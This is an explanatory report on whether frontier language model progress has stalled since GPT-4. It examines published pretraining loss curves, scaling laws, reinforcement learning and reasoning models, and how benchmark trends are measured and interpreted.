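# Is AI Progress Stalling? Evidence on the Capabilities of Frontier Models since 2023

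## What it would mean for AI progress to stall

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build chatbots, coding tools and research assistants on these models, and release new models every few months. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, observers have said several times that frontier models had reached a plateau, while organisations that track test results have mostly reported steady or accelerating gains.

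Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using the word "progress" to mean different things. A model can get better at predicting text, better at doing tasks, or more useful to its users, and any one of these improvements can stop for a while as the others continue. The way companies make models helps explain why.

### How a company makes a model

The first stage is pretraining. The company gathers a very large body of text, and the model, which starts as a mass of adjustable numbers containing no knowledge, predicts the next piece of text at every position. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has not been trained to answer questions or complete tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief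 scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this stage as training a predictor on a very large corpus, and most other methods as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

Researchers grade a base model on text kept out of its training by recording the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. Using natural logarithms, the loss would be 0.69 if the model gave every correct piece a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it gave each a probability of one quarter.

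The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and training shifts the model towards whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), the podcaster Rob Wiblin explains that RL has worked so well for coding and mathematics because a computer can check the result, so feedback is quick and plentiful. Such tasks are called verifiable. By contrast, the quality of a business strategy may take years to show, if it ever does. RL also shapes how a model behaves with users. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that RL teaches models to be helpful and honest, as well as to solve science problems and write code, and that pretraining loss does not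 depend on this stage.

Since late 2024, companies have also used RL to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models can do better on a question when the user lets them work longer, but this takes more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it.

A harness is the software around a finished model that gives it tools, a memory and a budget of attempts. A change of harness can look just like a change of model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an example from a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, made up of two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI switched on two settings so that its model GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning from step to step and condensed its history as that grew long. On one game, no frontier model had got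 past the first level under the official harness, but the same GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

### Models and plateau claims since GPT-4

| Date | Model | Company | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | The usual starting point for claims of a plateau |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | Text, images and sound in one model |
| September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full) | o1 | OpenAI | The company's first reasoning model |
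| December 2024 (announced), April 2025 (released) | o3 | OpenAI | Much stronger reasoning on a similar base |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | A larger base model without reasoning training |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Reasoning in the main ChatGPT product |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | A much larger model, by outside estimates |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Successor to September's GPT-6 Astra |
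| By November 2026 | Gemini 4 | Google | Google's current frontier model |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Anthropic's current model for general release |

Claims that AI progress has plateaued came in three waves. In late 2024, after press reports that larger base models were bringing smaller gains, commentators said AI was hitting a wall. Piper (2025) disputed this in *It’s getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, pointing to o3. In August 2025, much of the public considered GPT-5 a flop, although Wiblin places it on the existing trend. In 2026, the doubts turned to cost and real use. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, described a Stanford expert panel's judgment that scaling was reaching its limits and that AI was "not yet paying its way". Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that performance on real work inside OpenAI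 and Google fell far short of benchmark-based projections.

### Predicting text, doing tasks, being useful

OpenAI's models offer the best example of task performance climbing while text prediction barely improved. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet the testing organisation METR estimates that GPT-4 could do programming tasks that take a human about 4 minutes, and that GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2, could do tasks that take about 3 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) collected these estimates, which amount to a 45-fold rise, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. There is some doubt about whether the loss curve is really flat. OpenAI changed how it cuts text into pieces between GPT-4 and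 GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks Ord is probably wrong but grants that the held-out sample is small.

A model that predicts text better is not necessarily better at doing work, either. Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index that combines results on many benchmarks into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists both sets of figures. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to RL. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Its better base still had some value. GPT-4.5 lacked o3's reasoning training, so GPT-4o is the fairer comparison, and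 GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used open-weight reasoning models, whose trained weights anyone can download, to estimate how fast task performance could grow if text prediction stopped improving. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public index of the same type as Anthropic's but on a different scale. Among models whose base models predict text equally well, ECI scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure that this carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

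There is also a gap between doing tasks and being useful. Timothy Lee points out that benchmark tasks tend to be well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas at work tasks depend on one another, goals shift, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that the company Andon Labs had an AI manage. The AI hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no means of cooking them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many cafés with human owners fail too, but this was in 2026, when frontier models could often complete programming tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours.

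Small improvements in a model's ability can also make it much more useful. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work on their own) as "slop"; two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin's explanation is that the chance of an error at any single step had fallen low enough to make delegating work to agents worthwhile. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a job has 50 steps that must all go right, a model that is 98% reliable at each step finishes the job 36% of the time. At 99% reliability it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 95% of the time. Someone who needs the job done nine times in ten would gain almost nothing from the improvement to 99%, but could use the model at 99.9%.

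### Level, speed and acceleration

People also mix up how good models are, how fast they are getting better, and whether that pace is itself changing. Suppose the best model's score on some test runs like this:

| Year | Score (level) | Gain on the year before (speed) | Change in the gain (acceleration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 120 | +20 | |
| 3 | 135 | +15 | −5 |
| 4 | 145 | +10 | −5 |
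| 5 | 150 | +5 | −5 |

In year 5 the models are better than ever, but progress is a quarter as fast as it was in year 2, so an enthusiast and a sceptic could both accurately cite this table. Progress has slowed but not stalled. A stall would require the year 6 figure to be about 150 again.

Pretraining loss has recently been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then at a rate of about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, so its slope is much less certain.

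A one-off jump in capabilities can look like a lasting change in the rate of progress. According to Wiblin, Claude Mythos Preview brought about six months' worth of progress on Anthropic's index in three months, and the company's models then improved at the old rate for the next two. Someone measuring across the jump would have reported an acceleration, but might have reported a slowdown if they had started just after it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tried to separate these patterns statistically by comparing a constant rate of progress with several alternatives. On three of four measures, it found that reasoning models had brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, built from a set of unusual coding problems with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration.

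The measured pace of progress also depends on whether one tracks a single company or the frontier as a whole. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement on the ECI in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On that reading, each company sped up once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice.

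The choice of scale can determine whether AI progress appears to be stalling. If the length of task a model can handle doubles each period, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8, the gain in hours keeps growing while the gain in doublings stays at one per period. Both descriptions are correct, but the same data form a steepening curve on a chart in hours and a straight line on a chart in doublings. Percentage scores can make progress appear to slow, because they must flatten as they near 100.

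Progress can also fall short of expectations even as it speeds up. Just after GPT-5's release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to models that could complete eight-hour tasks. Models fell well short of that, but the length of tasks they could complete, as measured by METR, had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically.

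### What would count as a stall

Progress has stalled if its speed stays close to zero for longer than the gaps between releases can explain. The threshold is a matter of judgement and differs for the three kinds of progress.

Progress in text prediction would have stalled if, for about two years, a company's successive base models showed no fall in log-perplexity beyond measurement error on the same held-out text, despite more computing power or better methods. The models must come from the same company because each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared between companies. Two years is a sensible minimum because Wiblin expects companies to train a new largest-ever model only every year or two.

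A year without improvement in the best scores would be enough to show a stall in task performance, given how often new models appear. But scores would have to stay flat on several different kinds of test, under comparable harnesses and budgets, and the tests would need room for higher scores. MMLU, an older exam of general knowledge, has little room left. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which puts the highest meaningful score near 93%, and frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Its flat scores reflect this saturation and are little evidence of a stall in the models. A single release would not be enough evidence either. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, only tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61, on the combined index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. But on ExploitBench, a security test, it scored 100% to the older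 model's 78.5%, and on the ECI it scored 166 to 162, according to Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If scores kept rising in mathematics and code but stopped rising everywhere else, that would be a partial stall, and an important one, because most work is in other fields.

Usefulness would have stalled if people doing the same real work saved no more time with this year's models than with last year's, finished no more work, and could hand over no longer stretches of it. Weak returns so far do not show this, because returns can be low and still rising. The Stanford panel's remark that AI is not yet paying its way is about the level of returns against a very large outlay. Naam makes the more specific complaint that, at 80% reliability, benchmark-based estimates of the length of task a model can handle are 33 times OpenAI's internal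 figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure still grew between June and October 2026, though far more slowly than the projections implied. Rising revenue would not show that usefulness is rising, since a company can earn more by selling the same model to more people without anyone getting more from it than before.

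## Pretraining: whether larger and better-trained base models stopped paying off

The first claims of a plateau were about pretraining. For several years companies had improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. In late 2024, people inside those companies told reporters that the latest round of scaling had disappointed. At the time, outsiders could judge only from the finished products. Better evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December.

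### How probabilities become a loss

A model predicts text in pieces called tokens, which are often common words or fragments of rarer ones. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) calls the pretraining loss by another common name, cross-entropy. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 90%, 80%, 50% and 5% at four positions. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 1.00. Three quarters of the total comes from the 5% prediction. Doubling that probability to 10% would lower the loss by 0.17, whereas raising the 90% to 99% would lower it by only 0.02. A model can therefore lower its loss most by improving on the tokens it predicts poorly. In a computer program, these tend to come where the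 programmer decides what to do next, and are rarely brackets or keywords. However, a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss, as Ivanov points out, and could still be extremely capable.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.91 gives a perplexity of about 2.48, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about two and a half equally likely options. A loss of 0.76 gives about 2.14. This small difference compounds with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the model with the lower loss gives the correct text a probability about 3 million times higher. Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent. An ideal compressor would need 1.31 bits per token with the first model and 1.10 with the second, which would make the file about a sixth smaller.

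Nobody can tell from this what a model with a loss of 0.76 can do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### What the scaling law predicted

Companies spent so much on larger models because the loss had fallen so predictably. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

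L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the minimum possible loss, which is above zero because some text is unpredictable however well one knows the language. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

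With ten times the parameters, the size penalty shrinks to 10^−0.34 of its former value, or about 46%. The next tenfold increase removes 54% of what remains, which is a smaller amount. These are the formula's predictions for a model the size of Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained for the same paper, and for some larger alternatives:

| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
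| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times the parameters | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| Ten times the data | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| Ten times both | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the fourth row requires about a hundred times as much as the first, and it halves the part of the loss above the floor. The formula therefore predicted that each extra dollar would reduce the loss by less, more than two years before anyone reported that scaling had hit a wall. Evidence that scaling had failed would be a loss clearly higher than the formula predicts for the computing power a company used.

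Companies could also use the law to train better models with the same compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the text, took about the same compute to train and performed better. The law's constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. When Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the data in 2024, they put the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The constants also apply to DeepMind's mixture of text and would need to be refitted for another company's code.

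### The case that pretraining had run its course

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI employees told the outlet that Orion was not reliably better than GPT-4 at certain tasks, including coding. Days later Bloomberg reported similar problems at three companies: Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes, a coming version of Google's Gemini was not meeting internal expectations, and Anthropic's planned Claude 3.5 Opus had outperformed its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant. These accounts came from unnamed insiders and compared the models with internal expectations that outsiders could not check. Still, similar reports about three competitors at once suggested that the problem was not specific to one company.

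Ilya Sutskever's support gave the argument credibility in the field. He had co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist, and done as much as anyone to persuade the industry to scale. In the same month, he told Reuters that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he explained that computing power keeps growing but the supply of data does not, because there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel and said that pretraining as the field knew it would end. He expected other methods to take over, so his forecast applied to pretraining and not to AI as a whole.

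The formula makes his argument precise. If D cannot grow, the data penalty stays the same however much computing power companies spend on making the model larger. In the table's last row, an infinitely large model gains only 0.083 over the original, and the first tenfold increase in parameters provides more than half of that gain. How soon this limit matters depends on when the text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that companies would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Companies can stretch the supply somewhat by repeating text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can read the same text up to four times and learn almost as much as it would from fresh text, though the benefit fades with further repetition.

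OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it convinced many people that larger base models were no longer worth their cost. OpenAI charged outside developers $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million tokens of output, 30 and 15 times its prices for GPT-4o. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned at the launch that the model was giant and expensive and would not top the benchmarks. It scored 36.7% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model. Within two months OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers because the newer GPT-4.1 did similar work for much less money. For most purposes, a smaller model with reasoning training was a better deal than a bigger base model.

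The most recent version of the case that scaling is reaching its limits comes from AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the state of AI every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 12-person panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that the approach is running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. OpenAI published its loss figures on 22 November, twelve days after the report came out.

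### The loss figures OpenAI and Anthropic published

OpenAI had kept these figures secret because they help competitors. Pachocki says he released them to support a proposal that companies use loss as a shared measure when deciding how fast to go. The series covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The last column below gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model assigned to the correct next token.

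| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| o3 (April 2025) | about 0.902 | 2.46 | 41% |
| Lowest values in 2026 | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 44% |

Cotra and Denain at METR fitted two lines to the series and placed the bend in February 2026. At the later rate of 0.156 a year, nine months adds about 0.12, more than the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Raschka read the chart as confirming what he had been saying for a year, that pretraining had never plateaued and had only become boring while reinforcement learning got the attention. His account fits the end of the series better than the middle.

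Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve next to OpenAI's, and the loss falls over time in both. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology news site Techkoll, summarises METR's comparison of the two. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

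Nobody can use the two charts to rank the companies. Repetitive configuration files are easier to predict than unusual research code, so the same model would get a different loss on each company's codebase. The companies may also split text into tokens differently, which would change the average loss per token. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, since the same improvement in a model lowers the loss more on text that leaves more to learn. The date of a bend in the curve is safer to compare, because a real change in the pace of improvement should appear at the same time on any test text, as long as each company keeps its text and tokenization fixed.

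### Whether the fall in 2026 is real

A single loss figure averages over different kinds of text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures how well models predict text from 546 separate English and code domains, because the usual practice of testing on one undivided body of text hides differences between domains. OpenAI's sample is narrower because it comes from one company's code. Toby Ord has objected that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so they could improve on this sample without improving much at anything else.

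Ivanov tested the objection on 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured their base models' loss on three collections of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one collection tended strongly to do well on the others, and Ivanov concludes that the focus on code matters little. This is good evidence against the strongest form of Ord's objection. But each collection combined three datasets, and results on the individual datasets were not always so closely correlated. OpenAI's sample resembles one of those individual datasets. A correlation across many companies' models could also miss a change in one company's emphasis halfway through its series.

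Such a change could have a noticeable effect. Raschka gives the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still brings gains. If the 2022 law held for code on its own, tripling the code a model reads would cut the data penalty on code by about a quarter, even if the total amount of training text stayed the same. Companies can also have models write new programs and keep the ones that pass their tests, but they have no equally reliable way to produce good history or good prose. A data shortage would therefore be expected to affect code last, so a falling loss on code in the series is weak evidence that AI100's panel was wrong about text in general.

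Leakage is harder to rule out. OpenAI's codebase is private, which protects the sample from the usual form of leakage, where somebody posts test material on the web and it ends up in training data. But OpenAI might train its newer models on other internal code that shares functions and style with the sample. If the sample includes programs that OpenAI's models helped to write, their successors may predict it easily for that reason alone. A newer model may also have been trained on manuals for software libraries that did not exist when GPT-4 was in training, which would give it more knowledge but not greater intelligence. There is no evidence that any of this happened, but outsiders cannot check. To be confident that it did not, they would need the loss on several other sets of text, preferably ones written after all the models had finished training.

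The sample is small, but all 13 models were tested on the same text, so an unusually hard file raises the loss for all of them and its effect largely cancels out in comparisons between them. The bigger problem is that a small sample may be unrepresentative, which statistical error bars would not show.

The fit uses only thirteen points for two lines and a bend, and only some of them fall after February 2026. According to Techkoll, METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, so "seven times" is best taken as the middle of a wide range. The points are also not fully independent. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002, which suggests that OpenAI built o3 on much the same base as GPT-4o. The chart also places models by the date of release or evaluation, which may come long after pretraining ended. However, Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's latest internal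 model out of their fit. Mowshowitz notes a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2, so including it would have supported the faster line. The fall continues through several models, which makes it hard to dismiss as noise, even if its slope is uncertain.

### A new trend or a company catching up

If the fall is real, it could still be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) criticises METR's analysis for omitting what gw considers the default explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept buying chips. Around March 2026 it solved its problems with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had a backlog of ideas and computing power to use. gw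 estimates that five to six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for another large run or several overlapping ones.

The dates are consistent with OpenAI catching up in pretraining. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relays a report that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud and that Altman expected a strong model within weeks. Anthropic's curve also fits this explanation, because it appears to bend less than OpenAI's, as one would expect if Anthropic had not fallen behind and had less to catch up on. If a new discovery available to everybody had sped up pretraining, or if AI systems had begun to speed up research at both companies, the two curves would probably bend similarly. AI-assisted research could still be contributing to both OpenAI's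 catch-up and Anthropic's steady trend.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, the slope after February 2026 is a poor guide to 2027, and the average over the slow and fast years is a better one. That average, from GPT-4's 0.91 to below 0.80 in late 2026, is a drop of 0.03 a year or a little more, which is faster than METR's first line and much slower than its second. If the cause is a lasting change in how fast OpenAI finds improvements, the loss should keep falling at roughly the recent rate after the backlog is gone. Two or three more base models should be enough to tell which explanation is right.

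Brockman says in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI has "definitively answered" the debate over how far text models can go, and that these models will lead to artificial general intelligence. He was explaining why the company had staked its strategy on them. The loss series cannot support a conclusion that broad.

So far, the sharp change in base models has not produced the change one would expect in finished models' capabilities. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR found no matching bend in either the ECI or METR's own capability index. They suggest that models also differ in how much their answers improve with length, and that the balance between this skill and the quality of the base has varied over time in OpenAI's models. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR says it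 reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. Until someone confirms it, the faster fall in loss is evidence about pretraining, not about the overall pace of AI progress.

### The missing cost axis

All these figures plot loss against time, whereas the argument for a plateau was about loss against resources. Raschka asks for the same chart with training computation on the x-axis. Without it, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI found better methods or simply did a much larger training run.

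The computing power needed to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.80 depends heavily on the floor, E, which nobody outside OpenAI knows for this code. Suppose, as in the 2022 law, that halving the loss above the floor takes a hundred times the computing power. If the floor is 0.5, the improvement removes about a quarter of the loss above it and takes roughly 8 times the computing power. If the floor is 0.7, the improvement removes more than half and takes roughly 140 times as much. An eightfold increase between 2023 and 2026 would be modest by the industry's standards, while a 140-fold increase would strongly support AI100's view that scaling has become too expensive. Better algorithms would lower both figures by an unknown amount.

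### What the slow years concede

OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled for most of the period between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. The loss fell by about 0.008 between GPT-4 and o3, which were just over two years apart. METR's slope of 0.022 a year for the whole early period is higher mainly because it includes GPT-4.5, which was an exception, and the large step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI progress is accelerating, accepts that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

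GPT-4.5 supports neither side as clearly. It had the lowest loss of any OpenAI model yet, so a larger base did still predict text better, but it may have improved less than the 2022 law predicts. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote at its release that each increase of 0.5 in the company's version numbers meant about ten times as much pretraining computation. Under the law, a tenfold increase should remove about 29% of the loss above the floor. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, which would be a 29% reduction only if the floor were about 0.79. OpenAI's models have since reached about that level with the loss still falling, so the true floor must be lower, and GPT-4.5 gained less than the law predicts. The reports of disappointment in November 2024 were probably accurate.

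Part of the shortfall could come from the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many distinct tokens, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict on average. If it produced 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code and the company did not correct for this, every later model's loss would look about 0.028 too high compared with GPT-4's, which is nearly as large as GPT-4.5's entire measured gain. This would make progress in the slow years look slower than it was, but it could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again in the opposite direction.

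The loss of Anthropic's models kept falling during the years when OpenAI's stalled, and OpenAI later recovered. Mowshowitz dates the recovery to GPT-5.3 and observes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. OpenAI had reached that level a year earlier with a model too expensive to keep on sale, and returned to it once it had a base model it could afford to run. This suggests that progress in 2025 was limited more by the cost of running a better base model than by the ability to build one. Cost was still a constraint by the time of Spud. The Decoder reports that OpenAI decided to shut down its video app, Sora, to free computing capacity for that model and other priorities.

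## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as a second source of gains

In the years when OpenAI's base models barely improved, its gains came mainly from reinforcement learning (RL) on verifiable tasks and from much longer answers. How long the gains can last depends partly on the split between the two, because a company pays for RL once, during training, while longer answers add to the cost every time the model runs.

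### How a model learns from its own attempts

The company starts with verifiable problems, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer or programming tasks whose solutions must pass tests. The model generates several different attempts at each problem, because it selects words partly at random. A program marks the attempts, and training makes the correct ones more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. The company then repeats the process with the adjusted model on the next batch of problems.

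The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of this method in January 2025, with its model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per problem and compared each with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training pushes the model three times as hard towards a right attempt as away from a wrong one. If all 16 are wrong or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Trainers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. Training applies the same advantage to every word of an attempt, including false starts that contributed nothing.

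DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a base model with no other preparation. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. Attempts in which the model checked its work or tried a second approach were right more often, so training favoured them. DeepSeek later said this run cost about $200,000, less than 4% of the $5.6 million it had reported for the base model.

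OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before DeepSeek-R1, but published much less detail. Its charts showed accuracy on AIME rising both with more RL and with more time to think. With one answer per problem, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a scoring model to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Going from 74% to 93% therefore took a thousand times the inference compute. Ord cautions in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that charts like OpenAI's cannot show whether a model is thinking better or using brute force, because repeated guessing produces a similar line. He suspects that o1 did better than brute force.

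With o3, OpenAI increased both training compute and reasoning at the time of use about another tenfold. GPT-4o had scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

The clearest evidence that these gains are separate from pretraining is Kaplan's comparison of loss with AECI scores, which also covers o1 and three Claude models. oaoage and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report the same figures from it:

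| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Sonnets | 140 |

The AECI rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, compared with 10 points from GPT-4.5's larger base, so RL and longer reasoning together added about twice as much. Kaplan was arguing against a speed limit based on loss alone, and the AECI is his own company's index. But the loss figures for the GPT models and o-series come from OpenAI, and Epoch AI's public index also puts o3 above o1, at 147 to 143.

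The Claude models help separate the effects of training from those of thinking time. An October 2024 update, informally called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, did not reason at length and scored 3 points higher than its predecessor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, scored another 7 points higher. This is only one short series, and Anthropic may also have changed other parts of training.

### Ord's objection

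In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord accepts that reasoning models improved but argues that most of the improvement came from inference compute. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, assuming that both had the same base model. Kaplan's loss figures have since supported that assumption.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with different limits on its reasoning, so Ord could plot its accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote. He then measured how far Claude 3.6 Sonnet fell below that line at its own, shorter length. He credited this gap to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer answers:

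| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

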